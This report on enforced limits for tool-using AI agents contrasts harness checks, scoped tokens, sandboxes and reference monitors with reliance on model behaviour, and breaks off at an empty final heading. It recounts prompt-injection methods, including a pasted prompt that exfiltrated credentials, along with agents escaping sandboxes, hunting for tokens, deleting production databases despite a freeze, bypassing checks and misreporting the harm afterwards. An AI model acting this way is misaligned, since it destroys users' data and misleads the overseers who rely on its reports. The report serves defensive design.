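# Enforced limits on tool-using AI agents, compared with trusting the model

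## What a tool-using agent is and where limits can be placed on it

A tool-using AI agent is a language model, run in a loop, that acts through other software. It can run commands, change databases, send messages or spend money, and it sees the result of each action before choosing the next. An operator can rely on the model to behave well, supported by *model-level safeguards* such as better training, careful instructions or a second model that screens for problems. These safeguards make bad actions less likely but not impossible. The operator can also use *enforced controls*, which are limits that software outside the model applies regardless of what the model decides.

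In May 2026, six cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on using agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). They suggest considering alternatives to agents for repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. According to Digital Watch's summary, *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, they also advise organisations to use agents mainly for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and not to give them broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data.

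### The agent loop

On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. An ordinary program around the model, called the *harness*, runs the tools. The harness sends the model its instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools with the inputs each one accepts. If the model's reply contains a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the company's Claude models, says that the model "never runs anything on its own".

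*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In its example, the model emits a call to a tool named "shell" with a command that prints a file. Codex runs the command and appends the file's contents to the next query. A single user request can lead to hundreds of such calls.

Take an invented case, a customer-service agent at an online shop. It has four tools: read ticket, look up order, issue refund and send email. One refund goes through the loop like this:

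1. The harness sends the model its instructions, the four tool descriptions and a notice that ticket 4417 is waiting.
2. The model emits a call to read ticket 4417. The harness fetches the text, in which a customer writes that the kettle in order 88213 arrived cracked.
3. The model emits a call to look up order 88213. The harness returns the record: one kettle, $38, delivered on Tuesday.
4. The model emits a call to refund $38 on that order. The harness forwards the request to the payment service, which moves the money and returns a confirmation number.
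5. The model emits a call to send the customer an email with the confirmation number, and the harness sends it.
6. The model writes a closing note with no tool call in it, and the loop ends.

Steps 2 and 3 change nothing outside the conversation. Money moves at step 4 because the harness passed along a request and the payment service accepted it. Either program could have refused, but a refusal need not end the loop. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes an agent runtime in which the harness allows each proposed call, asks a person to confirm it, or denies it, and a denial goes back to the model as a message. The model can then propose a smaller refund, hand the ticket to a member of staff, or look for another way to get the same result.

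Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and the operator's harness usually receives no information about a call until it has finished. Anthropic's software still sits between the model and the action, but the operator's main choice is whether to switch the tool on.

### Where a limit can sit

The path from the model's text to the customer's bank account offers five places for a limit.

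| Place | A limit there, for the refund agent | Does it hold whatever the model does? |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Training against unjustified refunds; an instruction never to refund more than $50 | No. It only makes a bad refund less likely |
| The harness | A line of code that rejects any refund call above $50 | Yes, for calls that pass through the harness |
| The credentials | An access token (a secret string that proves the caller's authority to a service) that covers refunds but not new payments | Yes, unless the agent can reach a broader token |
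| The sandbox | An isolated environment whose programs can reach the shop's own systems and nothing else | Yes, for code that runs inside it |
| The receiving service | A payment service that returns money only to the original card and stops at $1,000 of refunds a day | Yes, for every request made with the agent's token |

The $50 rule appears twice in the table, once as an instruction and once as code, and the rest of this report is about the difference between them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, written by the company's engineers about their own agent products, describes instructions, classifiers and training as shaping what an agent tends to do, not what it can do. Jin and colleagues make the same distinction in their threat model. They treat the language model as an unreliable component that may misread a policy or be manipulated, and they do not count natural-language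 instructions as a reliable security boundary.

A check in the harness is only as reliable as whatever decides the result. Code that compares a number with 50 gives the same answer every time. Some harnesses instead use an *action classifier*, a second model that judges a proposed call before it runs. The harness enforces that model's decision, but the decision is a guess, and the classifier in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, misses about 17% of the overeager actions it should stop. A check may also not cover every tool. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex applies only to Codex's own shell tool. Tools from outside servers, such as those connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools and data), have to enforce their own guardrails.

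Credentials are safest when the model never handles them. If the harness attaches the payment token after the model emits its request, the token never enters the conversation, so the model cannot repeat it. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to its sandboxes, since a credential that never enters a sandbox cannot leak from it, no matter who or what caused the attempt.

The sandbox adds little protection for this agent because none of its four tools runs code chosen by the model. It would matter more if the shop added a tool that runs scripts to open customers' attachments. A coding agent depends on its sandbox far more because it routinely runs code the model chooses.

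The payment service is the last component that can refuse a refund, and its limits hold even if the harness has a bug. But it receives only an order number, an amount and a valid token, so it cannot distinguish a refund for a cracked kettle from one based on a made-up claim.

### Three sources of harm

Anthropic sorts the security risks of agents by their source. One source is a user who directs the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness. At the shop, the user is the employee who runs the agent and might tell it to clear a backlog by refunding every open ticket.

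The model may also take a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic reports that its models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, and have searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. More capable models make fewer plain mistakes, but the company finds them better at discovering unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Given an $80 claim and a $50 cap on each refund, the refund agent might, with no ill intent, issue two refunds of $40. Each refund would be within the cap, but the shop would have paid out more than it intended.

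The third source is an outside attacker, who may hack the harness by conventional means or use *prompt injection*, which is placing text where an agent will read it in order to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. Suppose a customer asks when a parcel will arrive and adds, in white letters on a white background, an instruction to end the reply with a limerick. The harness passes all the ticket's text to the model, including the white letters, and the injection has worked if the reply is sent with a limerick at the end.

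Prompt injection is possible because of how language models process text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely, because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, which includes both the shop's instructions and the customer's ticket. Developers can make attacks harder by training models to give priority to instructions or by marking which passages are data. David C still expects that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and advises designers to put more of their effort into safeguards that limit what the system can do and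 don't themselves depend on a language model.

The three sources can also combine. In February 2026, in an internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read a file of cloud credentials and post its contents to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 trials. The instructions came from an attacker, but a legitimate user had pasted them in, so there was nothing unusual for a classifier to detect. Anthropic concluded that only controls in the environment could have stopped the theft, by blocking the outgoing message or keeping the credentials file out of reach. Neither measure requires working out who is responsible for the request, which is a large part of the case for enforced controls.

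### How likely, and how much damage

Anthropic divides the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. The second part is called the *blast radius*, the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. Model-level safeguards mostly reduce the likelihood of failure, and enforced controls mostly reduce the blast radius.

An operator needs to ask both questions, as a hypothetical example shows. If the refund agent mishandles one ticket in a thousand and the shop receives 10,000 tickets a month, about ten go wrong each month. A model ten times as reliable would reduce that to one, but neither error rate limits how bad the worst case can be. An attacker can also keep trying, which is why Anthropic reports its injection results for both a single attempt and a hundred attempts.

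The most damage an agent can do depends on what its tools can access. With an unrestricted token, the refund tool could lose the value of every order the shop could refund. With the payment service's daily stop, it could lose $1,000 a day until somebody notices. A cap on refunds doesn't limit the email tool, which, combined with order lookup, could send one customer's address to another. Restricting email to the person who opened the ticket does not prevent this, because that person may be the attacker. The lookup tool has to refuse any order that does not belong to that person.

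David C suggests estimating the worst case for an agent that reads text from strangers by assuming that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. He also passes on a rule of thumb from a public exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing information from some party should drop to that party's privileges. Taken literally, this seems to forbid the refund agent, whose job is to read strangers' messages and pay some of them. A workable reading is that its refund tool should be no more powerful than a self-service refund form the shop would be willing to open to the public.

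Anthropic says that better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the potential damage has grown with the access people grant to agents. Anthropic's developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have rejected outright a year earlier. It accepts this risk because capable agents do valuable work that would be lost if they sat idle. That argument depends on being able to cap the damage, and in April 2026 Anthropic held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged the potential damage too great.

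### Two older ideas

Most of the thinking behind enforced controls dates from the 1970s. *Least privilege*, a principle from operating-system research of that period, means giving each program and user only the access the task needs. For agents, people now add that access should last only as long as it is needed. The principle limits what an error can affect, though it doesn't prevent errors.

The other idea is the *reference monitor*, a checkpoint that every request must pass and that the requester cannot alter. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set it out for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Defences of the time kept outsiders out, but Anderson's panel worried about a malicious user who already had a legitimate account and could run any program. An agent under an attacker's influence is in a similar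 position. The panel required that the checking mechanism be tamper-proof, always operate, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. A Honeywell system of the day failed the last two requirements because its memory checks switched off whenever the operating system acted on a user's behalf, and the operating system had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. The US government's catalogue of security controls still describes the reference monitor in nearly the same words (reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*), but none of the catalogue's standard baselines include the control, not even the one for high-impact systems.

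Designers of agent systems have applied the idea directly, and each of the 1972 requirements raises a practical question. Tamper-proofing means that the agent must not be able to edit its own rules. The refund agent has no tool for doing so, but a coding agent with write access to its own configuration might be able to.

Whether a check covers every action depends on where it is placed. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor at the boundary of an agent's isolated environment, is based on the observation that a check on tool calls covers only the actions an agent declares. Such a check is enough for the refund agent, which can act only through its four tool calls, but not for an agent with a shell, where one declared command can start a program that opens files and network connections of its own. *AgentBouncer* (2026) therefore places its checkpoint at the system call, the request a running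 program makes to the operating system each time it needs to open a file or a connection.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the mechanism be small and fully testable. When a system call falls outside AgentBouncer's prepared list, a language model decides whether the call is necessary and safe. Every call still goes through the checkpoint, but nobody can test a language model's judgement as exhaustively as Anderson's panel intended. *Agenra* (2026) keeps to the older standard, with a core of checking functions that carry mathematical proofs. Its threat model describes what the proofs do not cover. If someone has corrupted the company directory, the monitor will follow its lookup rule correctly and approve the wrong address. The monitor also cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote. If a shop forgets to tie order lookups to the customer who opened the ticket, the monitor will approve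 every lookup.

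## Learning from incidents in which agents had broad access

Companies often discover that a rule is missing only after an agent has done damage. Three cases have enough public documentation to examine in detail: a deleted database at the software company PocketOS in April 2026, another on the coding platform Replit in July 2025, and an outage at Amazon Web Services in December 2025. In each case, without any attacker involved, the agent used access that people had given it or left within its reach, and the receiving system accepted its requests as legitimate.

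### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April, Cursor's coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes before customers see them. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems.

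To do that, the agent needed an access token. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he didn't know that it also authorised destructive operations across Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway commands. The agent sent one deletion request, and Railway's servers carried it out in nine seconds without requiring confirmation. The volume held the production database and the backups that PocketOS could see.

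On Saturday morning, people came to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it, then spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had signed up after the backup was made were still paying for the service but had no accounts in the restored database.

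Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's account a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He and Crane agree on the sequence of events but disagree about whether a Railway token's access can be limited. Crane wrote that tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token effectively gives full administrator access. Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access, from the whole account down to a single project or one environment within it. PocketOS's token had the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice clear, and that the easiest route gave more access than the job required.

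Railway's narrower tokens restrict where a token works, but Crane needed to restrict what it could do, so that it could change domains but not volumes. Abdelwahab mentions permissions that specific only for OAuth, a scheme in which a user authorises an outside app. If the domains and the database belonged to the same project and environment, even Railway's narrowest ordinary token might have allowed the deletion.

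They also differ on backups. Crane quoted Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and concluded that PocketOS had never had real backups. Abdelwahab replied that Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer, even if the customer has set up no others, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Both statements can be true, since Crane could not see the copies that survived. Those copies were little help to him on Saturday morning, with people waiting at the counter, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still hadn't told him whether it could recover anything.

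The data was restored on Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, an ABC News report (Leib, 2026), says that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, put the restoration time at 30 minutes. That counts from when the two men got in touch, about two days after the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

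Railway then changed the behaviour that had made the deletion final. Customers who deleted a volume through the dashboard already had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API and began delaying the deletion of backups too.

A token that covered only domains would have stopped the deletion, because Railway would have refused the request. Keeping the token out of any file the agent could open would also have stopped it. The 48-hour delay would have let Crane reverse the deletion himself within minutes of noticing it, though it would not have prevented the mistake.

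Railway had built most of its protections into its dashboard, which the agent never used. Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through Railway's MCP server instead, arguing that its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That is true only if the server is the agent's sole route to Railway. An agent with a command line and a token on disk can still call the API directly, as this one did. The long-standing requirement that a reference monitor cover every route applies here too.

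PocketOS had model-level safeguards. Crane's project had written safety rules, and he was paying for the strongest model on offer. When he asked the agent to explain itself, it produced a list of the rules it had broken, which Crane presented as a confession. But the rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in *git*, the program developers use to track versions of their code. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the rule's wording didn't cover the deletion, even though its intent is obvious to a person.

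The confession is also poor evidence of why the agent acted. A language model asked to explain an action will write a plausible explanation, but it may not match what produced the action. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents as offline tests and compared the agents' reports with their actions. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent's closing message left out or denied the harm. The request that reached Railway's servers is much better evidence of what the agent did than anything it wrote afterwards.

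Crane partly blames Cursor, whose documentation advertised guardrails against commands that alter production systems. He also cites an earlier case, from December 2025, in which a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in the mode meant to keep the agent read-only until a person approves its plan. Limits in the harness can have bugs like any other software. Nobody has explained publicly why Cursor's guardrails didn't stop the PocketOS deletion, and neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented when Tom's Hardware reported the recovery.

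### Replit, July 2025

The agent at Replit had its access from the start, unlike the one at PocketOS, which had to search for it. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, had spent nine days building an app on Replit by describing what he wanted and letting the company's agent write the code. He then declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything. By SaaStr's count, he gave eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent kept making changes and deleted the production database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

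The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. Replit offered no switch to enforce it, and SaaStr concluded that a true freeze was impossible on the platform. Lemkin also hadn't realised that his test version and his live app shared one database, so the agent could write to live data even when it was working on the test version.

The agent told Lemkin that rollback, Replit's function for restoring an earlier state, would not work. It was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. If he had believed the agent, he would have written off data that he could still restore. He later told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement instead of relying on it. The Stack, a technology news site, said the affair looked like "a social media storm in a vibe-coded teacup" ("vibe coding" is slang for this way of building software), which is fair if the affair is judged only by its lasting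 damage.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company started rolling out separate databases for development and production that same weekend, and promised better rollback and a planning mode in which a user can talk to the agent without risking the code. Separating the databases is the change that would have prevented this deletion. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode amounted to an enforced freeze, since it protects the code only while the user stays in it.

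According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. The agent can still affect production indirectly, because if it removes a column from the development database, publishing the app removes that column from production too. Replit flags changes that could delete data, offers a trial run on a copy, and waits for the user's approval, so the protection then depends on the user reading the warning carefully. Under the previous system, a copied app shared the original's database, including the live version, and Replit shut down the last of those shared databases only in June 2026.

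Wang and colleagues tested how much the shared database mattered. In their reconstruction, an agent has to fix a bug during a code freeze, and the project's automated tests recreate a table in the live database each time they run. An agent that runs the tests to check its fix therefore wipes 1,206 production records. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions. When the tests used a temporary database and everything else stayed the same, the records survived all 15 sessions.

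That is good evidence that a shared database is dangerous during an unenforced freeze. It is weaker evidence about what happened to Lemkin, because in SaaStr's account the agent ran destructive commands after its queries came back empty, and that account includes no test suite. Results also differed between set-ups. When Wang and colleagues ran the same rebuild in Codex and Claude Code, both agents asked for permission and neither deleted anything, though each had only three tries.

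A shop that wants its refund agent to issue no refunds over a holiday weekend can write that into the agent's instructions, or it can suspend the agent's refund token on Friday evening and restore it on Monday. While the token is suspended, the payment service rejects every refund the agent attempts, regardless of how the agent interprets its instructions.

### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

The Amazon case is less certain, because the only detailed accounts come from unnamed employees and from Amazon, which was defending its product. Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and uses. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, had let Kiro change a system in mid-December. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment",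 which caused a 13-hour interruption.

According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the engineer's permissions. A change of this kind would normally have needed a second person's approval, but in this case it did not.

Amazon published a rebuttal the same day, attributing the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It argued that a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions in a cloud system) could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. The company said the interruption was limited to Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that it received no customer inquiries. It told the Financial Times that the engineer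 had "broader permissions than expected". Neither side has explained how the engineers restored the service.

The two accounts agree about access. The Financial Times reported that an agent inherited an engineer's permissions and needed no second approval, and Amazon described a role that permitted more than it should have. In both accounts, the system accepted a request to delete a live environment, which it would have refused if the role had lacked that permission. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to production, which is also an enforced control.

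Amazon goes further and concludes that AI was not the cause. It is right that a limit on a role applies equally to an engineer, a script and an agent, which is much of the appeal of such limits. But a role only determines which actions are possible, and the engineer or the tool still has to choose one. An engineer with the same permissions might not have deleted a running environment to fix it. Amazon told reporters it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, and called the involvement of one a coincidence. Outsiders can't check this because the company's review of the incident is internal.

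Accounts also differ on how serious the interruption was. It reportedly lasted 13 hours; Amazon calls it brief, but its statements give no duration. Amazon has pointed out that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting, but has not said whether that default was switched on in December or whether the engineer approved the deletion. Employees also told the Financial Times of a second disruption, involving a different Amazon coding assistant. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon, so the dispute is over which part of the company it affected.

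Wang and colleagues tried to recreate the deletion as a cloud-operations task, but no model, old or new, repeated it. The public reports give the harmful command but little of the conversation and tool output that came before it, so anyone recreating the incident has to guess the rest. The researchers suspect that this missing detail is why the replication failed. They note that a failed replication does not show that a report is false.

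A similar argument arose in March 2026 over outages at Amazon's retail site. Fortune (2026) relays reports that an internal document first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, but that the reference was gone before the meeting the document was written for. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Because a person made the change, limits on an agent's tool calls would not have prevented the incident.

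### Smaller cases from Anthropic's log

Most companies don't publish mishaps that never reach the news. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives some examples from the company's internal log of misbehaviour by its own agents. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) from a shared repository. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. A third tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database.

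Anthropic adapted five more cases from the log to show what its action classifier should block. The table's last column adds an enforced control that would work without a classifier.

| What the user wanted | What the agent did | An enforced control that would apply |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean up old branches" | Matched remote branches against a pattern and issued a delete | A repository that refuses to delete shared branches without a maintainer's approval |
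| A task that ran into a login error | Searched settings and configuration files for other tokens | No other tokens anywhere the agent can read |
| "Cancel my job" | Picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it | A cluster that lets users delete only their own jobs |
| Help with debugging a script | Prepared a command to post the script on a public code-sharing site | An egress control that blocks posts to that site |
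| A deployment, which failed a preliminary check | Tried again with an option that skips the check | A deployment server that always runs the check itself |

The PocketOS incident began with the token search. Anthropic distinguishes overeager behaviour, where an agent goes beyond what the user would approve, from honest mistakes about how much an action will affect. The PocketOS agent seems to have done both. It used a credential it had found and, by its own later account, assumed that the volume belonged only to staging.

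None of the controls in the last column is new, and several have drawbacks. A user who asks for a branch clean-up may want the shared branches deleted too, and would then have to wait for a maintainer. The rule about jobs protects colleagues' jobs, but the agent could still cancel the wrong one of the user's own.

The log is limited as evidence because Anthropic has not said how many entries it contains or how many sessions produced them, and chose these examples to explain a product. To test the classifier, Anthropic collected 52 overeager actions from sessions in which an employee either refused the action or flagged it afterwards, so the set cannot include harmful actions that nobody noticed.

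### What incident databases collect

Several organisations compile public reports into databases. The AI Incident Database groups news stories and other reports about one event into a single numbered record. Its entry on PocketOS, number 1469 on the database's *Railway API* page, draws on three reports and records that Railway helped to recover the data. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that covers hazards as well as actual harm. The monitor's software clusters news articles and generates a description with labels for the type of harm and the people affected.

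Those generated descriptions can go out of date or be wrong from the start. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* does not mention that PocketOS got its data back, and it lists the company, which serves car rental firms, under real estate. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* lists "permanent data loss" among the harms, although Lemkin had recovered the data, so a count of permanent losses based on the monitor would include one that didn't occur.

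Errors in incident records are common. Wang and colleagues checked 253 records against the most detailed source they could open for each, such as a company's own review or a researcher's disclosure. They corrected 76, usually because a number, date or model name was wrong. Another two conflicted with their sources. In one of those, according to a headline, an AI agent had wiped a completed season of a Swedish TV series, but the broadcaster investigated and found that people had made the mistake.

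For someone choosing controls, the larger gap is that general databases don't require an entry to state which tools an agent had or whether a safeguard was in place. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) tried to collect this information in *The Agent Incident Registry*, which catalogues 487 agent-related events with a supporting quotation for each. For 390 of them, the sources contain no information on how any control performed. The field for what the agent's tools could access is blank in all 487. The researchers disclose a conflict of interest, since they work for a company that sells agent security, but these gaps hardly help the company sell its products.

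### Why the record gives no failure rate

Whether an incident enters an incident database depends first on whether somebody notices and publishes it. Crane, a founder, lost his database in nine seconds, and his post about it drew more than 6.8 million views within days. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a failure that went unnoticed for six months. A developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a small development dataset, and the agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month. The developer found out from a bill for $2,400, for work that should have cost about $30.

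Al Hasan and Biswas looked for such cases in the public issue trackers of 13 coding models and tools, where users report problems. They used three language models to filter 16,586 reports, then read the remaining ones themselves and confirmed 547 safety failures in ordinary use. In one, a user told the agent to add new code without touching any existing code. The agent edited a configuration file anyway, the system failed to start, and the agent then claimed to have undone a change that was still there. Few of these failures would make the news, but the researchers rated 326 of them as high or critical in severity.

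Issue trackers have their own bias. People report problems that annoy them enough, and a company whose agent leaked a customer list is unlikely to disclose that publicly. Cases where a control worked almost never appear in any source. If Railway had refused the PocketOS agent's request, the refusal would have appeared in a log but not in a post on X.

The sources also differ on which dangers are common. Among the 199 incidents that Wang and colleagues judged suitable for rebuilding, 89 were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products, and 76 of those were prompt injection. Another 72 had caused harm in actual use. Of these, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injection. The leading causes were actions on the wrong target and unchecked authority, as in the three incidents above. Preparing only for prompt injection would therefore have prevented very few of the documented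 losses. Visibility probably explains part of the difference, because a successful data theft can go unnoticed for months while a missing database is obvious.

Even a perfect list of failures would not give a failure rate. The number of public incidents is roughly the number of agent runs times the chance that a run goes wrong times the chance that a failure becomes public. Outsiders can observe only the product of the three. Wang and colleagues' catalogue has 13 suitable incidents without an attacker from all of 2025 and 77 from the first ten months of 2026. More agent use, more press attention or worse agent behaviour could each explain that rise.

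The same gap makes comparisons between governed agents, which run under enforced controls, and ungoverned ones unreliable. Suppose the record held 40 deletions by ungoverned agents and ten by governed agents, and that failures in both groups were equally likely to become public. If ungoverned agents had done twice as many runs, they would have failed twice as often per run. With four times as many runs, the two rates would be equal, and with ten times as many, the governed agents would have the higher rate. The two groups would also differ in other ways. Companies tend to put controls on the agents they worry about most, and a company that keeps good logs will find failures that another would miss.

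Kumar and colleagues state that their registry cannot show how well controls work. Among its records in which a generative AI agent acted, 54% of those with fully autonomous agents involved real harm, against 8% of those in which a person had to approve the agent's actions. This difference is weak evidence for the approval step, because the approval group has only 25 records, and 23 of them are security flaws that researchers reported or demonstrated, which seldom involve a real victim. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the whole registry for how each event had come to light, the shares were 45% with full autonomy and 41% with required approval, and they consider even those numbers too weak to support a conclusion.

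Rebuilding incidents avoids part of the problem, because the experimenter sets the number of runs and changes one thing at a time. Across all their rebuilds, Wang and colleagues found that agents on five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions. When the hazard was removed and the task left unchanged, the rate was at most 1%. The choice of model explained 2% of the variation in harm and the choice of incident 75%, which favours fixing the environment over choosing a better model. The model still matters somewhat. On the 63 rebuilds that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could complete, it caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models.

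These percentages come from situations the researchers chose because something had already gone wrong in them, and nearly all the sessions ran in simulated environments. They show that a particular hazard causes harm, but not how often a working agent will encounter it.

An operator can estimate that number more closely for its own agent. The shop knows how many tickets its refund agent handles, so it can count the refunds that the $50 cap rejected, the lookups refused because the order belonged to someone else, and the payments that staff later reversed. Thirty rejected refunds in 10,000 tickets would be a rate of 0.3%, though some of the thirty may be honest claims for expensive items.

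## Deciding how far to rely on the model's own behaviour

Public incident reports understate the value of a well-behaved model because nobody reports the times an agent decided not to delete a database. An operator deciding how far to rely on a model therefore has to look at tests, where researchers count harmless runs as well as harmful ones.

### The case for trusting the model

People can only write rules for situations they have thought of. Suppose a customer tells the shop that her new heater gives off sparks, and asks for her $45 back. The refund is below the $50 cap, the order is hers and the email will go to her own address, so every enforced control permits the agent to confirm the refund and close the ticket, even though she still has a dangerous heater plugged in. A good model would tell her to unplug it and would alert the staff, since other customers own the same heater. The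 shop could add a rule about sparks, but that rule would not help if the next ticket concerned a pram with a slipping brake.

*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) revises OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI regards instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value, but argues that more capable models need judgement in situations that instructions don't cover. It retired much of its detailed guidance on style and is exploring ways to teach models the reasons behind its principles. OpenAI still keeps firm boundaries and subjects the model's judgement to human oversight, so the update is not an argument for removing outside limits.

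Enforced limits also have drawbacks in ordinary use. The $50 cap delays every honest customer whose kettle cost $80, and it lets through a fraudulent claim for $20. A model that could reliably tell honest claims from dishonest ones would get both cases right.

Models have also become hard to manipulate. Anthropic reports that, on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. When attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt them along the way, they succeeded in about 5 to 6% of cases.

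### What a 0.1% success rate means over a year

An employee who meets one trickster a month and an agent that meets twenty a day are in different positions, even if they are equally hard to fool. Say the shop's agent receives 20 hostile tickets a day, or 7,300 a year, and each has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that all of them fail is 0.999 multiplied by itself 7,300 times, so the chance of at least one success is

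1 − 0.999^7300 ≈ 0.9993,

or over 99%. On average, about seven attacks a year would work. A model ten times as resistant would still leave a 52% chance of at least one success. To bring the yearly chance down to 1%, the shop would need a model that fails about once in 700,000 attempts. The result also depends on the number of attacks: at 20 hostile tickets a month instead of 20 a day, the yearly chance is 21%.

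The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, so each ticket has the same 0.1% chance whatever happened to the others. The benchmark gives reason to doubt this. A hundred independent attempts at 0.1% would produce at least one success 9.5% of the time, but the benchmark measured 5 to 6%, even though the attackers could learn from their failures. A likely explanation is that attacks succeed repeatedly in a few situations and always fail in most others.

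The shop can allow for some of this by starting from the measured figure for 100 attempts. A hundred hostile tickets arrive every five days, which makes 73 batches a year. If each batch has a 5.5% chance of containing a success, and the batches are independent of each other, the yearly chance is 1 − 0.945^73, or about 98%. But the batches may not be independent either. If an attack's success depends mostly on the particular agent, its tools and its instructions, then a shop can't tell from a benchmark average whether its own agent would resist every attack all year or fail every week.

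Real attackers also differ from those in the benchmark. Many would resend the same clumsy text, which lowers the chance of success. But a fraudster who finds wording that works will reuse it and may share it, so a second success is much more likely than the first.

### When the attacker's request comes from the user

The benchmark figure does not predict the result of Anthropic's exercise of February 2026, in which a prompt pasted in by a deceived employee led the model to send out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 trials. Safeguards that judge actions by the user's wishes can catch an instruction hidden in a customer's ticket to refund a stranger's order, because the refund conflicts with what the shop asked for. When the user pastes the instruction in, there is no such conflict to detect. Training a model to follow its user more faithfully would not have helped, and might have made the theft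 succeed more often.

Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the script would have done the same. A model that instead refused to send credentials to any outside address, no matter who asked, would get in the way of ordinary work, because some developers have good reasons to move credentials between systems.

The result of 24 out of 25 comes from repeating one prompt, so it shows how reliably that prompt works once someone has pasted it in, not how often employees fall for such emails. Researchers later posted the prompt in Anthropic's internal Slack to discuss it, and a colleague pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team added a marker string to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

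In the shop's case, an email that appears to come from its payment provider might ask staff to paste a "reconciliation task" into the agent, listing 30 orders to refund. Nothing in the agent's instructions forbids this, and the request comes from an employee who is allowed to ask for refunds. The daily limit at the payment service would still apply.

### Replaying the summer's incidents

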